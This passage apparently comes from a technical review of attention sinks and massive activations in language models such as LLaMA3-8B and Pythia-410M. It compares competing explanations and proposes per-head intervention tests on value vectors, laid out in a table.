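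In LLaMA3-8B, removing the first feed-forward block's contribution to the start token kept the entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 bits rather than 0.02, and reduced the sink ratio from between 85 and 100 per cent to zero. Massive activations therefore produce both the low entropy and the attention sinks in this model. But the bound on entropy holds however varied the other 100 tokens are, so low entropy does not show that the model has compressed the text. Each block also receives a normalised copy of the hidden states, in which the first token's vector is about as long as any other token's.

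Nor do sinks depend on this kind of compression, since models with changed normalisation can form them without massive activations.

The paper's wider theory is compatible with scaling. It divides the network into early layers that mix information broadly, middle layers where sinks act as no-ops and stop most of the mixing, and late layers that refine the prediction. In Pythia-410M, the weight on the start token in the middle layers differed between two prompts, while mixing in the early layers hardly changed. A scale factor that responds to the text would produce such differences, but the comparison covers only two prompts.

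### Which measurements separate the accounts

The explanations based on over-mixing, short-range attention and surplus attention require the dominant token to have a large attention weight and a small value vector. Those based on tagging and broadcasting require a value vector that changes the output. The reference-frame explanation can fit either case, depending on whether the key or the value provides the reference. The compression explanation concerns the size of the hidden state and makes no prediction about the value vector.

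The length of the sink's value vector, compared with the rest of the head's output, gives a first indication. It is not enough, because a long value could be a constant bias or a message about the text. Interventions on a trained model could distinguish these:

| What the sink does | Set its value to zero | Use its value from another text | Fix its weight at the head's average |
|---|---|---|---|
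| Scales the output | Little effect | Little effect | Large effect |
| Adds a constant bias | Large effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Adds a constant tag to some tokens | Large effect | Little effect | Large effect |
| Broadcasts information about the text | Large effect | Large effect | Depends on whether all tokens need it equally |

The first two tests should leave all attention weights unchanged, and the third should keep the relative weights of the ordinary tokens. A head may do several of these things at once, so the tests have to be run on each head individually, and separately for the first token and later sinks.

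Fesser and colleagues ran the two value tests in vision transformers. In language models, the published results with zeroed values are consistent with scaling in heads with very strong sinks. But zeroing the first token's value in every head clearly harmed Qwen3-8B, so in other heads that value may act as a bias or carry a message. Replacing it with the value from another text would show whether those heads use the first token as a constant.
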